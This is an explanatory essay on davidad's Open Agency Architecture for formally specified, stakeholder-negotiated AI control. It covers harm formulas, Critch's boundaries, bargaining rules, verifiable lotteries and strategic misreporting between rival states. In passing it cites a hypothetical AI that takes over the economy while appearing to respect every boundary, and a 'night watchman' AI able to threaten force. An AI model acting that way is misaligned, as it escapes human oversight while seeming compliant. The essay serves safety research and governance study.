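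In the 2022 plan, davidad would use the comparison with doing nothing only at first, while the system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale. After that, the dangerous features of the world would have to stay near zero, whoever caused them. A duty not to cause harm would become a duty to prevent it, and rival states would want to know when that change takes effect. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps the comparison as an example of what the programme's specifications should be able to express.

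The word "harmed" still has to be formalised. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting where possible. For a power grid, the number of hours a hospital goes without power may be a good enough substitute. They also suggest using several specifications at once, so that a mistake in one need not be disastrous.

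### Turning a wish into a formula

Most ministers could not write such a function, so AI elicitors would draft it for them. Suppose Y's energy ministry tells an elicitor to keep the hospitals running. The elicitor proposes that no hospital may lose mains power for more than ten minutes at a time, and officials approve this.

A second elicitor then searches for bad cases. It finds one in which every hospital loses power for nine minutes, gets it back for one, and loses it again, all day. The ministry adds a daily limit. The next search finds a history in which the hospitals have electricity but no water, because the controller has switched off the pumping station. The ministry adds a requirement for water. Each change would be a patch to the specification, and people would review it as they review patches to the world model. A later change to the model could require them to revisit the wording.

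Such a search can reveal a missing demand but can't prove that none is missing, because whether people would reject a history is not a formal property that a checker could verify for every case. Dalrymple's objection to red-teaming therefore applies here. A policy in OAA may come with a mathematical proof, but the list of demands behind the proof depends on a form of red-teaming. People can at least correct that list line by line.

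For rival states, the search would also produce sensitive information. The histories Y rejects would reveal what Y fears, so Y would probably want to run its own elicitors on its own computers and share only the finished demands.

### Why not leave the judgement to people?

A commenter on davidad's post questioned the need for formal specifications. The commenter argued that people do not have formal specifications in their heads and judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. They would have to use informal judgement to decide whether to trust the specification, so why not apply that judgement directly to the AI's plans?

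davidad replies that informal judgement is "buggy and inconsistent". Different people disagree, and the same person may judge two equivalent situations differently. He does not want a complete formula for human values. He wants a property that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. His precedent is law, which over history has drawn increasingly formal bright lines around what counts as definitely bad.

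The comparison with law only partly supports him. Courts decide what "reasonable" means in cases that legislators did not foresee, whereas a model checker applies the text exactly as written. OAA's nearest equivalent to a court is the stakeholders' review before deployment. But rivals have a separate reason to formalise, because if X and Y leave the rule to informal judgement, they must agree on whose judgement to use, and neither is likely to accept the other's.

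### Prohibitions and boundaries

Most desiderata in OAA would be prohibitions. Kolly and Segerie explain that the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, not to settle everything people value. A few desiderata would describe the task itself, since an AI system that only avoids harm would achieve nothing.

X and Y could also add as many prohibitions of this form as they liked, and at least one policy would always satisfy them all, provided they used the same baseline. A controller that behaves exactly like DoNothing can never violate the harm formula, because nobody can both suffer a harm and escape it in the same history. Demands for benefits can be impossible to satisfy together, since two states can each ask for most of the same water.

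davidad hopes to express many prohibitions through one idea, the protection of boundaries. The idea comes mainly from Andrew Critch, who gives as examples a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a computer firewall and a national border. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he divides the world into four parts:

- V, the inside of a living system
- A, the part of its boundary through which it acts
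- P, the part through which it perceives
- E, everything else

The symbols are Critch's, and V here has nothing to do with the set of people in the harm formula. A and P together form an approximate Markov blanket. In a perfect one, anyone who knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about what the inside does next by also looking at the outside. Critch measures the departure from this ideal with two quantities:

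infiltration = I(next V and A ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(next P and E ; V | A, P, E)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing improves a prediction of another, and the terms after the bar are already known when the prediction is made. Radiation that damages the organs without passing through the senses counts as infiltration, but a shout does not, because it reaches a person through the ears, which belong to P. A lie also arrives through the senses, so it would not count by this measure alone, which is a serious gap if a state fears propaganda as much as sabotage.

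Critch suspects, though he calls this speculation, that rivals could agree on boundaries more easily than on other preferences, because they can describe boundaries using widely shared concepts such as information and causation. This is plausible for a national border, since both sides can observe a missile crossing it whatever they think of each other's government.

His mathematics is unfinished. It relies on one global clock that moves in steps, which davidad calls clearly inadequate in the 2024 dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. davidad would prefer to record only which events can influence which others. Scott Garrabrant, whose related theory of "Cartesian frames" divides the world into an agent and its environment, wants a definition that does not depend on time.

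### What boundaries leave out

According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad thinks OAA could probably protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer. A bullet or a virus crosses a person's boundary from outside, but a tumour grows within it, and an AI system that removed the tumour uninvited would itself cross the boundary. A state could still build a cancer service, but it could not expect this specification to require one.

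In the dialogue, davidad admits that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from operating even on a patient who had consented. Critch begins his answer with two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary, because each decides to open its own. davidad would like a general theory of such "boundary protocols" but does not yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

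He also agrees that boundaries are not sufficient, and that the specification would need separate clauses for clean air, clean water and a manageable number of other things. The location of a boundary can also be a choice. A commenter on the dialogue points out that property and sovereignty depend on law and custom, which vary widely. Mathematics is unlikely to remove that choice. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues examine how theorists of living systems use Markov blankets, and find that in some of these uses the new conclusions come from added premises rather than from the blankets themselves. Similarly, X and Y could not find their disputed border by calculating mutual information.

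These gaps bear on the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, the claim that some list of understandable limits would make human survival very likely. The commenter who imagined the withdrawn AI denies that any finite list could do this. His other examples are the surgeon and killing Hitler in 1940. He thinks most people would have called the killing ethical even though it violated a boundary. The compilation's author replies that the surgeon's patient consented, and that an AI that broke a promise to support people would be stealing from them. For the Hitler case, the author considers minimising the total number of violations, but dislikes how close this comes to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total good and bad effects.

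The examples prove less than the commenter claims. davidad does not need a list that gives the right answer in every moral dilemma, since a list that wrongly forbids some good acts could still keep humanity alive. The slow takeover of the economy is a better objection, because in that example people die while the AI appears to respect every boundary. A clause against making people dependent on the AI might fix this. But the hypothesis remains unproven, because nobody has published a list that holds up when people try hard to find further counterexamples.

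### Sorting the demands of two rivals

Suppose X and Y have each drafted their demands. Three kinds of demand seem to need different treatment, though the OAA documents do not classify rivals' demands.

| Kind of demand | Example | What the parties could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prohibition | No AI system may help anyone to release an engineered virus | Write it once and check every policy against it |
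| Conflicting demand | Each state wants its own factories to lose power last | Leave it to the bargaining step |
| Demand about relative power or harm to the rival | Each state wants the stronger armed forces | Restate it or keep it off the agenda |

Two states can agree on the wording of a prohibition but specify it with different functions. Both might forbid "attacks on power grids", but X's function may count only outages of more than an hour, while Y's also counts dormant hostile software in the control room. The elicitors could run both functions on thousands of simulated histories and show the negotiators each history where the results differ. Diplomats often leave such words vague so that everyone can sign. Formal specifications would remove that option, which could prevent a later quarrel or block the agreement altogether.

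Demands for superiority are easy to formalise, but no policy can satisfy both sides' demands under one model. If X and Y each require at least a 90% chance of being the stronger, the two probabilities must add up to at least 180%, which is impossible because only one state can be the stronger. Both demands could be satisfied if each state used its own model, but only because each expected the other to be wrong.

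Elicitors might help by asking why X wants superiority. They could show X two histories, one where it is stronger but gets invaded and one where it is weaker but nobody can invade it. If X prefers the second, its real demand is for security, which Y can have too. If X still insists on superiority, the two states have a conflict that better wording will not resolve.

Some demands may aim only to harm the rival. Kolly and Segerie hope that red-teaming would help identify and remove harmful desiderata, but they are unsure how robust this would be. It seems better to exclude such demands at the agenda-setting stage, because once a demand enters the bargain, a state could ask for something in return for dropping it.

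### An illustration: a ban on crossing borders

Suppose that states X and Y agree to prohibit anything under the AI system's control from crossing either state's border without permission. The rule is clear and looks ideal, but it can affect things that a state relies on.

The first difficulty is espionage. Y watches X's missile bases to get early warning of an attack. In Critch's terms, an invasion is infiltration and a leaked secret is exfiltration. A ban on infiltration alone would stop drones and hostile software but could allow photographs from orbit, which put nothing into X. Also banning exfiltration might forbid the photographs. X, which has more to hide, might prefer the wider ban, while Y might feel less safe under it than with no agreement.

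Deterrence is harder to specify. Suppose the AI manages the communications satellites that Y's missiles need, and the states limit the yearly probability that any weapon relying on those satellites crosses a border to one in 10,000. In the model, X has a 0.1% chance of attacking each year while the satellite links work, and Y would retaliate after 90% of attacks. The probability of a forbidden crossing is then 0.09%, nine times the limit. A policy that cuts the links in a crisis reduces this probability to zero and so meets the specification. But without the threat of retaliation, the chance that X attacks rises to 2%, and the rule doesn't cover X's army, which uses its own radios.

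The harm formula could detect this problem. People in Y who die because the AI disabled their deterrent would have lived if it had done nothing. But the result depends on a model of how X's leaders respond to threats. If the model lists everything they might do, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour, X might attack under any policy. In the worst case, the deterrent then doesn't prevent war, but the deaths that retaliation would cause still count.

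The parties could permit crossings in response to an earlier crossing. The elicitors would then look for abuses, such as a staged incursion that gives one side an excuse to strike, or hostile software planted years before the rule took effect. Each repair needs another definition, so the simple boundary gradually becomes a long arms control treaty. It may be wiser to keep the first AI systems away from anything that military forces need.

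davidad has imagined a more radical answer. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) collects his remarks about a "night watchman", an AI system that would prevent its citizens from going to war. It would be able to threaten force credibly, perhaps only to defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". States would then no longer need to deter each other. But he accepts that everything would depend on the watchman never failing, and a nuclear power would have to trust it more than its own arsenal.

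### Agreeing on a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right starting point. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate those norms. They reject the common approach of maximising people's combined preferences. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and may lack a common scale for comparing some of those values. Combining preferences can also hide the difference between what people want and what they consider acceptable.

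This difference could help X and Y. X's ministers may want their factories to keep running while Y's hospitals lose power. They might still agree that a shared grid operator must supply hospitals on both sides before any factory, if only because they would want the same protection for X's hospitals. The two governments could then agree on the operator's duties without having to agree on the value of each other's citizens.

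OAA partly fits this view. Its shared prohibitions could be negotiated norms, but its bargaining solver still needs a number for what each policy is worth to each stakeholder. A government may refuse to state how many factory closures equal one death. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that allow ranges or leave some options unranked, but a solver would need further rules to choose between unranked policies. They also favour many AI systems with different roles over one powerful system serving humanity as a whole. That preference fits a shared grid better than it fits davidad's original aim of ending the acute risk period. Power would still need to be balanced under negotiated norms, since a strong state can also press for a definition of the role that favours it.

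ARIA has funded work on both approaches since 2025. One of the six sociotechnical research teams it lists, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on deliberative AI specifications. Another, led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick, works on combining safety preferences through social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Cullen O'Keefe's project is about AI that follows the law, and Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe are trying to build a field around better formal models of society.

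Ammann would judge success by whether specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". She also wants methods that work when people's attitudes to risk are only partly known, as they would be between rivals. Hostile states do not appear in any of the six project titles, and a method that works for a citizens' panel could fail with delegates who cannot disclose their instructions from a defence ministry.

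## How does the bargaining step choose a policy?

When states X and Y each want their own factories to lose power last, formal specifications can record the conflict but not determine whose preference prevails. OAA uses a bargaining solver to resolve such conflicts by choosing one policy, or a lottery over policies, from those produced in training. The stakeholders then vote on whether to deploy the result.

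### From many weightings to a short list

Suppose X and Y want one controller for their shared grid. Developers train candidates under different weightings of the two states' demands. With weight w on X's demands, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

w × (worth to X) + (1 − w) × (worth to Y)

Suppose the runs produce three controllers, P, Q and R. Each state scores them on its own scale, on which having no agreement scores 1.

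| Policy | Worth to X | Worth to Y | Weight on X's demands that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | Above 57% |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 33% to 57% |
| R | 3 | 8 | Below 33% |

With two sets of demands, 11 training runs cover every weighting in steps of 10%. With ten sets there are 92,378 weightings, too many for developers to try. The 2024 call for research that ARIA issued under Dalrymple suggests multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains policies for several rewards at once. Researchers would use it to explore the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal policies, aiming to reach the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of iterations.

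In the example, this could save work by mapping the frontier in five training runs. The first two runs, at the extreme weightings, produce P and R. Those policies score equally when X's demands have a weight of 6/13, or about 46%, so developers could try that weighting next, which produces Q. The last two runs, at the weightings where Q ties with P and with R, produce nothing better. This assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weighting. Real training often doesn't, so it could miss Q.

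Weighting can also rule out a compromise. For example, a controller worth 5 to X and 6.5 to Y would never be chosen, because Q or R scores higher under every weighting. The parties lose nothing if they accept lotteries, since a coin toss between Q and R is worth 5 to X and 7 to Y on average.

Any controller that breaches the 3% limit on blackouts is excluded before the bargaining, however much both states like it. The solver then calculates how much each state values each remaining controller and discards those that are not Pareto-optimal. P, Q and R all remain, but a controller worth 6 to X and 5 to Y would be discarded because Q is better for both.

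### Two ways to choose

The plan doesn't give a formula for the final choice. davidad asks only for a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, and P, Q and R would all qualify. The roadmap that Kolly and Segerie reproduce says that the bargaining mechanism must be worked out before laboratories commit themselves, and describes it as "a bit like the S-process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, uses the S-process to combine several advisers' valuations into one set of grants. The comparison is limited because a grid has only one controller at a time and can't be divided among the parties as easily as money can among applicants.

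Economists have two well-known formulas for this problem. John Nash's solution, from 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement:

(worth to X − 1) × (worth to Y − 1)

| Policy | X's gain | Y's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| R | 2 | 7 | 14 |

Nash's rule picks Q, and no lottery has a higher product. He proved that his is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

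- The result is Pareto-optimal.
- If the options look the same from both sides, both sides gain equally.
- A party cannot change the result by rescaling its numbers, for example by multiplying them all by 100.
- Removing an option that the rule did not choose leaves the choice unchanged.

The condition on rescaling is valuable between rivals, because nobody has to say how many units of X's welfare equal one of Y's.

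Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last condition and proposed a different rule in 1975. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than having none. X could gain at most 9, from P, and Y at most 7, from R. Q gives X 6/9 of its maximum, or 67%, and Y 5/7, or 71%, so the rule must move slightly towards X. If t is the probability of P and the rest goes to Q, the fractions are equal when

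(6 + 3t) / 9 = (5 − 4t) / 7

The solution is t = 1/19, so the rule chooses a lottery with an 18/19 chance of Q and a 1/19 chance of P, which gives each state 13/19, or about 68%, of its maximum gain.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's last condition with monotonicity. Suppose the menu improves so that, for any given gain to X, Y can gain at least as much as before, while the most X can gain stays the same. Then Y must not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate this. If developers find a new controller worth 9 to X and 5 to Y, its product of gains is 32, so Nash's rule chooses it over Q and Y's gain falls from 5 to 4. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Y's gain rises from 4.79 to 4.87.

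Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also has a weakness. Suppose a tighter blackout limit eliminates P, which their rule chose with a probability of only 1/19. Nash's rule still picks Q. But the most X can gain is now 6, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule switches to a lottery with a 70% chance of Q and a 30% chance of R, and X's expected gain drops from 6.16 to 4.8.

Either formula would therefore give the states a reason to disagree about which controllers to train. Under Nash's rule, Y would have a reason to oppose a search that might find the new controller. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, X would want developers to train a controller as extreme as P, even if it were unlikely to be chosen, because its existence would raise what X can claim. The states should also agree on the formula before they know the candidates. Once they have seen P, Q and R, X will argue for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule,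 which gives it slightly more, and Y will argue for Nash's.

### Why the draw has to be public

If the lottery gives P instead of Q, X gains three units and Y loses four. If X runs the draw on its own computer and announces P, Y cannot tell whether P came up by chance, which has a 1-in-19 probability, or X cheated. Nash's rule avoids a draw here only because training found Q. If P and R were the only policies, the rule would give P about a 44% chance and R about 56%, and much more would depend on the draw.

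davidad would take the randomness from a verifiable source such as drand, a network of computers that jointly produce random numbers in public. A group called the League of Entropy launched its network in June 2019, as Kudelski Security's *drand and the League of Entropy is LIVE* (2019) reports. In Cloudflare's *Inside the Entropy*, the internet company gives elections and lotteries as examples of decisions that need randomness outsiders can audit.

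The method relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. Cloudflare's *Cryptographic Background* describes a setup phase followed by a beacon phase. In the setup, the participating computers, or nodes, generate a key together so that each holds only a share of it. In every later round, each node uses its share to make a partial signature. According to drand's documentation, once the network has collected a threshold number of these, it combines them into one signature and hashes it, turning it into a random-looking number.

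Suppose the threshold is 11 of 20 nodes. A state that controlled ten of them could not work out the number early. It could not influence it either, since each round has only one valid signature, whichever 11 nodes contribute. It could stop the draw by withholding all ten, but everybody would notice.

X and Y could instead try to generate a random number themselves. Each would make a cryptographic commitment to a secret number and reveal it later, and they would add the two numbers. But whoever reveals last already knows the total and can refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes a similar problem with RANDAO, the randomness source of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, where the last participants in a cycle can bias the output. The paper requires a source whose outputs are unique, unpredictable before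 a scheduled time, and publicly verifiable afterwards. Its software accepts only a drand network as its source.

To use drand, X and Y would publish in advance the number of a future round and a rule for reading its output. They might agree to divide the output by 19 and deploy P if the remainder is zero and Q otherwise, a calculation anyone could then repeat.

The states would not always need a draw. If each deployment lasted a week, they could run P every nineteenth week and Q in the others. This would work only if the weeks were roughly alike, since one week of P in a severe winter could be worse for Y than several in spring. If a deployment lasted several decades, the states could not alternate between policies this way, and the draw would be a single large gamble.

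### What the stakeholders vote on

Before they vote, stakeholders receive reports that compare the solver's choice with what is expected to happen without it, which may be much worse than the situation today. X might accept a controller that is less reliable than the present one if the reports show the old grid deteriorating.

This comparison leaves out the other candidates. If the draw gives P, Y should prefer it to no agreement, because P is worth 2 to Y and no agreement is worth 1. davidad does not say what follows a rejection, but if it leads to another draw, Y would vote against P and hope for Q, because it expects 5.79 from a new lottery. X would then stop trusting the lottery. The states could prevent this by voting on the lottery before the draw, or by agreeing that a rejection ends the process for that period.

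The plan's weighted majority vote is an odd rule for two states. If state X has 60% of the votes, it decides everything alone, and if each state has half, either can block a decision. The plan lets a weighted majority adopt a different rule, so X could use its 60% to choose unanimity, but that would mean giving up its sole control. With three states holding 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, any two form a majority, so the smallest has as much power to make or break a majority as the largest.

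Majorities can also treat a minority badly even when everyone reports honestly. In a case study of machine learning based on stakeholders' preferences, summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers showed that a non-robust aggregation method can produce a tyranny of the majority. The coalition would therefore have reason to look for a rule between simple majority and unanimity.

### Research on rules for collective consent

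ARIA's 2024 call offered £3.4m to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of research on topics including "quantitative bargaining solutions". Dalrymple asked which mechanisms could best handle irreconcilable differences in goals, preferences and tolerance for risk. One suggestion was to give each trajectory a single score that combines the parties' reach-avoid specifications, which name the conditions a system should reach and those it must avoid. ARIA later funded Markus Brill's project on combining safety preferences.

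*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) came out of that project. It studies which options a group should consent to at all, leaving the final choice among them to a later step. Each voter reports how good each option is and which options are acceptable. Any number of options can pass, from none to all.

They examine three reasons for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, they define a "disapproval veto core". A group making up a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer the same options to it, and those options make up more than 1 − s of the menu. A united fifth of the voters can therefore block up to the fifth of the options it likes least, whatever the other voters prefer.

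This rule can let through options that hardly anyone accepts, so Dong and colleagues also propose an "approval-weighted" version, under which an option that most voters reject never passes. This version compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the option, not with the whole electorate. If everyone outside the objecting group approves, 20 objectors among 100 voters can block the worst quarter of the options, and 40 can block the worst two thirds.

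In the grid example, suppose X accepts only P and Y accepts only R. Under the original veto core, each state can block the other's favourite, which it ranks last of the three, so only Q is left, although neither state has accepted it. Under the approval-weighted version, no policy passes. If both states also accept Q, both rules select only Q. For two rivals, then, the approval-weighted rule comes close to a mutual veto, while the original rule forces a compromise on them.

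The experiments used five datasets: 319 sets of AI-generated answers to ethical prompts, 600 synthetic elections, nine surveys about political elections, 60 kidney allocation cases, and 60 dilemmas for self-driving cars. A plain majority threshold selected an option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 AI-answer cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. The original veto core selected an option accepted by less than half of the voters in 52 of the 319 AI-answer cases and in every political, kidney and driving case. The approval-weighted rule did neither in any case, as the theorems guarantee. The results for the other two rules are more useful because they show that these failures are common in realistic data.

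The voters in these datasets were individuals, and the theory assumes that voters answer truthfully. Governments might not answer truthfully if they have something to gain, and the paper leaves strategic behaviour to future work.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, look for a lottery that every stakeholder will accept. Goldberg is also a member of Brill's project. Their method asks for much less information than a bargaining formula. It proposes a lottery, and each stakeholder answers only yes or no, according to whether the lottery's expected value meets a private minimum. In one of their examples, three stakeholders consider three options, and each option fails for somebody:

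| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The mixture satisfies all three. When a stakeholder rejects a proposal, the algorithm asks that stakeholder about mixtures of an acceptable and an unacceptable option until it has found the exact tipping point. Several tipping points give the boundary between all the lotteries that the stakeholder accepts and all those it rejects. The next proposal respects every boundary found so far, and the process continues until everyone accepts or no possible lottery remains. For n stakeholders and m options, with values specified to a precision of ε, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

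n² + n × m × log(1/ε)

A proof that no lottery will work is also useful, because developers then know to train new policies instead of prolonging the talks. For example, if X and Y each insist on at least a 60% chance of their own favourite policy and value no other policy, no lottery can satisfy both.

The method has two drawbacks for rival states. Once the algorithm has used a state's yes-or-no answers to find its boundary, that boundary reveals exactly how the state trades one option against another. The method also stops at the first lottery that everyone accepts, which may not be fair. For example, P is better than no agreement for both X and Y, so the search would end at P if P were proposed first and each state's minimum were the value of no agreement. The method could test whether an acceptable bargain exists, but the parties would still need a formula to choose among acceptable bargains.

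Ammann still lists preference aggregation and quantitative bargaining among the programme's open challenges in her 2026 thesis. The new results are about consent and acceptability. Neither paper trains policies and then bargains over them, so neither tests the complete step.

### Who counts, and for how much

The choice of stakeholders can affect the result as much as the formula does. Economists add weights to Nash's rule by raising each gain to a power:

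(X's gain)^w × (Y's gain)^(1 − w)

The rule picks Q with equal weights, as before, and with any other weight on X between 37.5% and 61.5%. Two states with a good compromise available may therefore not need to agree on exact weights. But if X has 75% of the weight, the rule picks a lottery with a 7/16 chance of P and a 9/16 chance of Q, and Y's expected gain falls from 5 to 3.25.

A party could raise its weight by adding seats. Suppose X persuades the coalition to admit its national grid company, whose interests are identical to X's, and the solver multiplies the gains of all three stakeholders. X's side now has two thirds of the weight, and P gets a 1/6 chance. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, adding a copy of X doesn't change the outcome, because the copy has the same maximum gain as X and gets the same fraction of it. But with three or more different parties, their rule can pick an outcome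 that isn't Pareto-optimal, so the solver would need a modified version.

The founding documents leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should get. Other methods of AI alignment raise the same questions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss them for language models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment*, and argue that social choice theory is well suited to answering them. Developers who train a model on people's judgements of its answers must decide whom to ask, what criteria those people should use, and how to combine the results. The theory can show what follows from a particular set of weights, but Y would still reject weights based on military strength, and X might reject weights based on population.

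The parties must also decide whose model the solver uses to value the policies. If each state values them by its own beliefs, both may expect more from a bargain than it can deliver. Credal sets add a technical difficulty, because Nash's formula and its rival both assume that a lottery is worth the average of its parts, and a lottery judged by its worst case can be better than that. In the earlier coin toss between the pipeline and the cable, for example, the worst-case risk was 2.5%, although each policy's was 4%. The solver would therefore have to evaluate lotteries directly, because it could miss good bargains if it only averaged the worst cases.

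### A political bargain in place of alignment

One of Kolly and Segerie's main criticisms is that OAA puts a political bargain "in place of outer alignment". Outer alignment means giving an AI system a goal that matches what people really want. Under OAA, stakeholders would negotiate the goal, but the negotiations might be hard to organise and might produce a bad one. The formula cannot prevent a bad goal, because it counts only what the stakeholders value.

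davidad accepts part of the charge. In the comments on his post, he writes that he would not object to the claim that OAA "routes around" the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He calls his plan a compromise, motivated by short timelines and insufficient theoretical progress.

In his governance note, he presents the bargain as a reason for decision-makers to join a coalition rather than race. They are more likely to join if they can see how its members will govern the result and if everyone does better than under the status quo. He concedes that this depends on them believing that even the winner of a race would face a real chance of catastrophe. A government that expects to win safely would see less reason to share control.

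Another reply, supported by the work of Conitzer and colleagues, is that in ordinary alignment methods someone also chooses whose wishes count, usually the developer. OAA would at least make that choice open. This is a good answer to the complaint that the plan is political, but it doesn't show that the bargain would be safe.

The safety of the bargaining step depends on what the parties may trade. If the solver chooses only among policies that already meet strict limits on catastrophe, a bad bargain might leave Y with more blackouts than it deserves, but it should not endanger everyone. However, Kolly and Segerie expect most desiderata to conflict, and their examples include not increasing people's probability of dying. If the parties can bargain over desiderata like that one, they could trade safety for advantage. X and Y would therefore need to agree, before any training, on which limits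 the solver may never relax.

Stakeholders could test the solver on a smaller decision before relying on it for such a choice. davidad suggests that early versions of OAA could help them decide how to divide money, time and computing power among research projects. A poor bargain would waste part of a budget, and the parties could see whether those who lost out accepted the result.

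## Would the bargain hold between rivals?

The bargaining solver can find a policy that states X and Y both prefer to no agreement, but it cannot stop a state from arming before the talks, misreporting its values, leaving once it grows stronger, or defying a vote it loses. OAA's founding documents give little guidance on these dangers. Economists and political scientists have studied all of them, but applying their results to OAA requires inference.

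### Fallbacks and threats

Each party's fallback is what it gets if there is no bargain, and economists call the pair of fallbacks the disagreement point. For two friendly countries that share a grid, the fallback is the old controller, but for rivals developing advanced AI, it is continued competition, which each may hope to win.

In the earlier example, controller P was worth 10 to X and 2 to Y, Q was worth 7 and 6, and R was worth 3 and 8. With a fallback of 1 for each state, Nash's rule picked Q. Now suppose X expands its own AI programme until having no agreement is worth 5 to it. X's gain from Q falls from 6 to 2, so the rule shifts towards P. If t is the probability of P and the rest goes to Q, the product of the gains is

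(2 + 3t) × (5 − 4t)

This is highest at t = 7/24. X's expected payoff rises from 7 to about 7.9 and Y's falls from 6 to about 4.8, although the controllers are exactly as good as before.

Y can respond in the same way. Suppose that arming costs either state 0.4, and that it raises X's fallback to 5 or Y's to 4. After paying for their weapons, the states end up with these payoffs:

| | Y does not arm | Y arms |
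|---|---|---|
| X does not arm | X 7, Y 6 | X 6, Y 6.1 |
| X arms | X 7.5, Y 4.8 | X 6.6, Y 5.6 |

Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. But if both arm, the rule picks Q again and each has wasted 0.4. Between AI rivals, arming could mean rushing to train a more capable system before the talks, which would add to the danger that led them to negotiate.

Fallbacks also depend on what each side threatens to do. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover this by having each party first choose what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. Suppose X has armed and Y has not, and Y threatens to close a gas pipeline, which would cut X's fallback from 5 to 1 and Y's from 1 to 0. Nash's rule then selects Q again, and Y gains about 1.2 without having to carry out its threat.

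Y would prefer to keep the pipeline open if the talks did fail, so Nash's theory needs some way to hold parties to their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the same two parties make contracts repeatedly. An OAA policy that came up for renewal every week would put X and Y in roughly that position, so threats might work better than in a single negotiation. Threats could also prevent an agreement, as when X binds itself to accept only P while Y binds itself to accept only R.

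Confidence can have the same effect as a threat. If X expects to get 8 from a race and Y expects to get 5, no mixture of the three controllers satisfies both, because a mixture worth 8 to X is worth only 4.7 to Y.

The solver could best respond to arming by treating X's new fallback of 5 as a minimum that X must receive, while still measuring X's gains from its original fallback of 1. Q gives X 7, so the rule would keep Q, and X would gain nothing by arming unless it could push its fallback above 7. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a similar treatment for groups within a larger bargain, in which the amount a coalition could secure by itself limits the outcome but is not subtracted from its members' payoffs. Extending this to a single state would be a political choice, and a state that had already armed would argue against it. X and Y would therefore need to fix the starting values before either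 had much to gain from changing them.

Another reply is to accept that states will make threats, and to make those threats less destructive. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes agreements to reduce the harm from conflict while bargaining as if that harm had not changed. X and Y could agree that a failed negotiation would lead to a brief, harmless interruption of the gas supply, but enter the full damage of a closed pipeline into the solver. This would leave a successful bargain unchanged and reduce the damage from a failed one. The idea suits OAA because the solver works from numbers that the parties can fix in advance. But Y would have to stick to the harmless interruption after the talks had failed, when it would be angriest.

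### Lying about what a policy is worth

The solver also needs each state to report how much it values each policy, and a state can lie. Suppose that both fallbacks are 1 again and that X reports honestly. The table shows what happens when Y understates how much it values Q, the compromise.

| What Y says Q is worth to it | What Nash's rule chooses | Real payoff to X | Real payoff to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
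| 6 (the truth) | Q | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | Q with probability 11/12, R with 1/12 | 6.67 | 6.17 |
| 4.5 | P with probability 44%, R with 56% | 6.08 | 5.36 |

If Y says Q is worth 5 to it, Q appears to serve Y poorly, so the rule compensates Y with a chance of R. If Y says 4.5, Q appears worse than a mixture of P and R, so the rule drops Q and both states are worse off. The rule would also drop Q and draw between P and R if both states lied moderately, with X saying Q was worth 5.5 to it and Y saying 5. Either lie would have benefited the state that told it if the other state had been honest.

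Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied the incentive to lie in 1979, when two parties divide a single good such as money. Nash's rule gives less to a party that fears risk. If one party values an amount x at √x and the other values it at x, the cautious party gets a third of the total. It would get half if it pretended not to mind risk. Crawford and Varian showed that each party does best to pretend this, whatever the other reports, so the two split the good equally. A government worried about electricity for its hospitals would have the same reason to hide its fear.

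Joel Sobel extended the analysis in 1981 to bargains over several goods. He found that when both parties lie about their preferences, they can still reach the division they would get by starting with equal shares and trading at market prices. Lying therefore does not always ruin a bargain, but Sobel assumed that each party knows the other's true preferences, and rival states often lack that knowledge.

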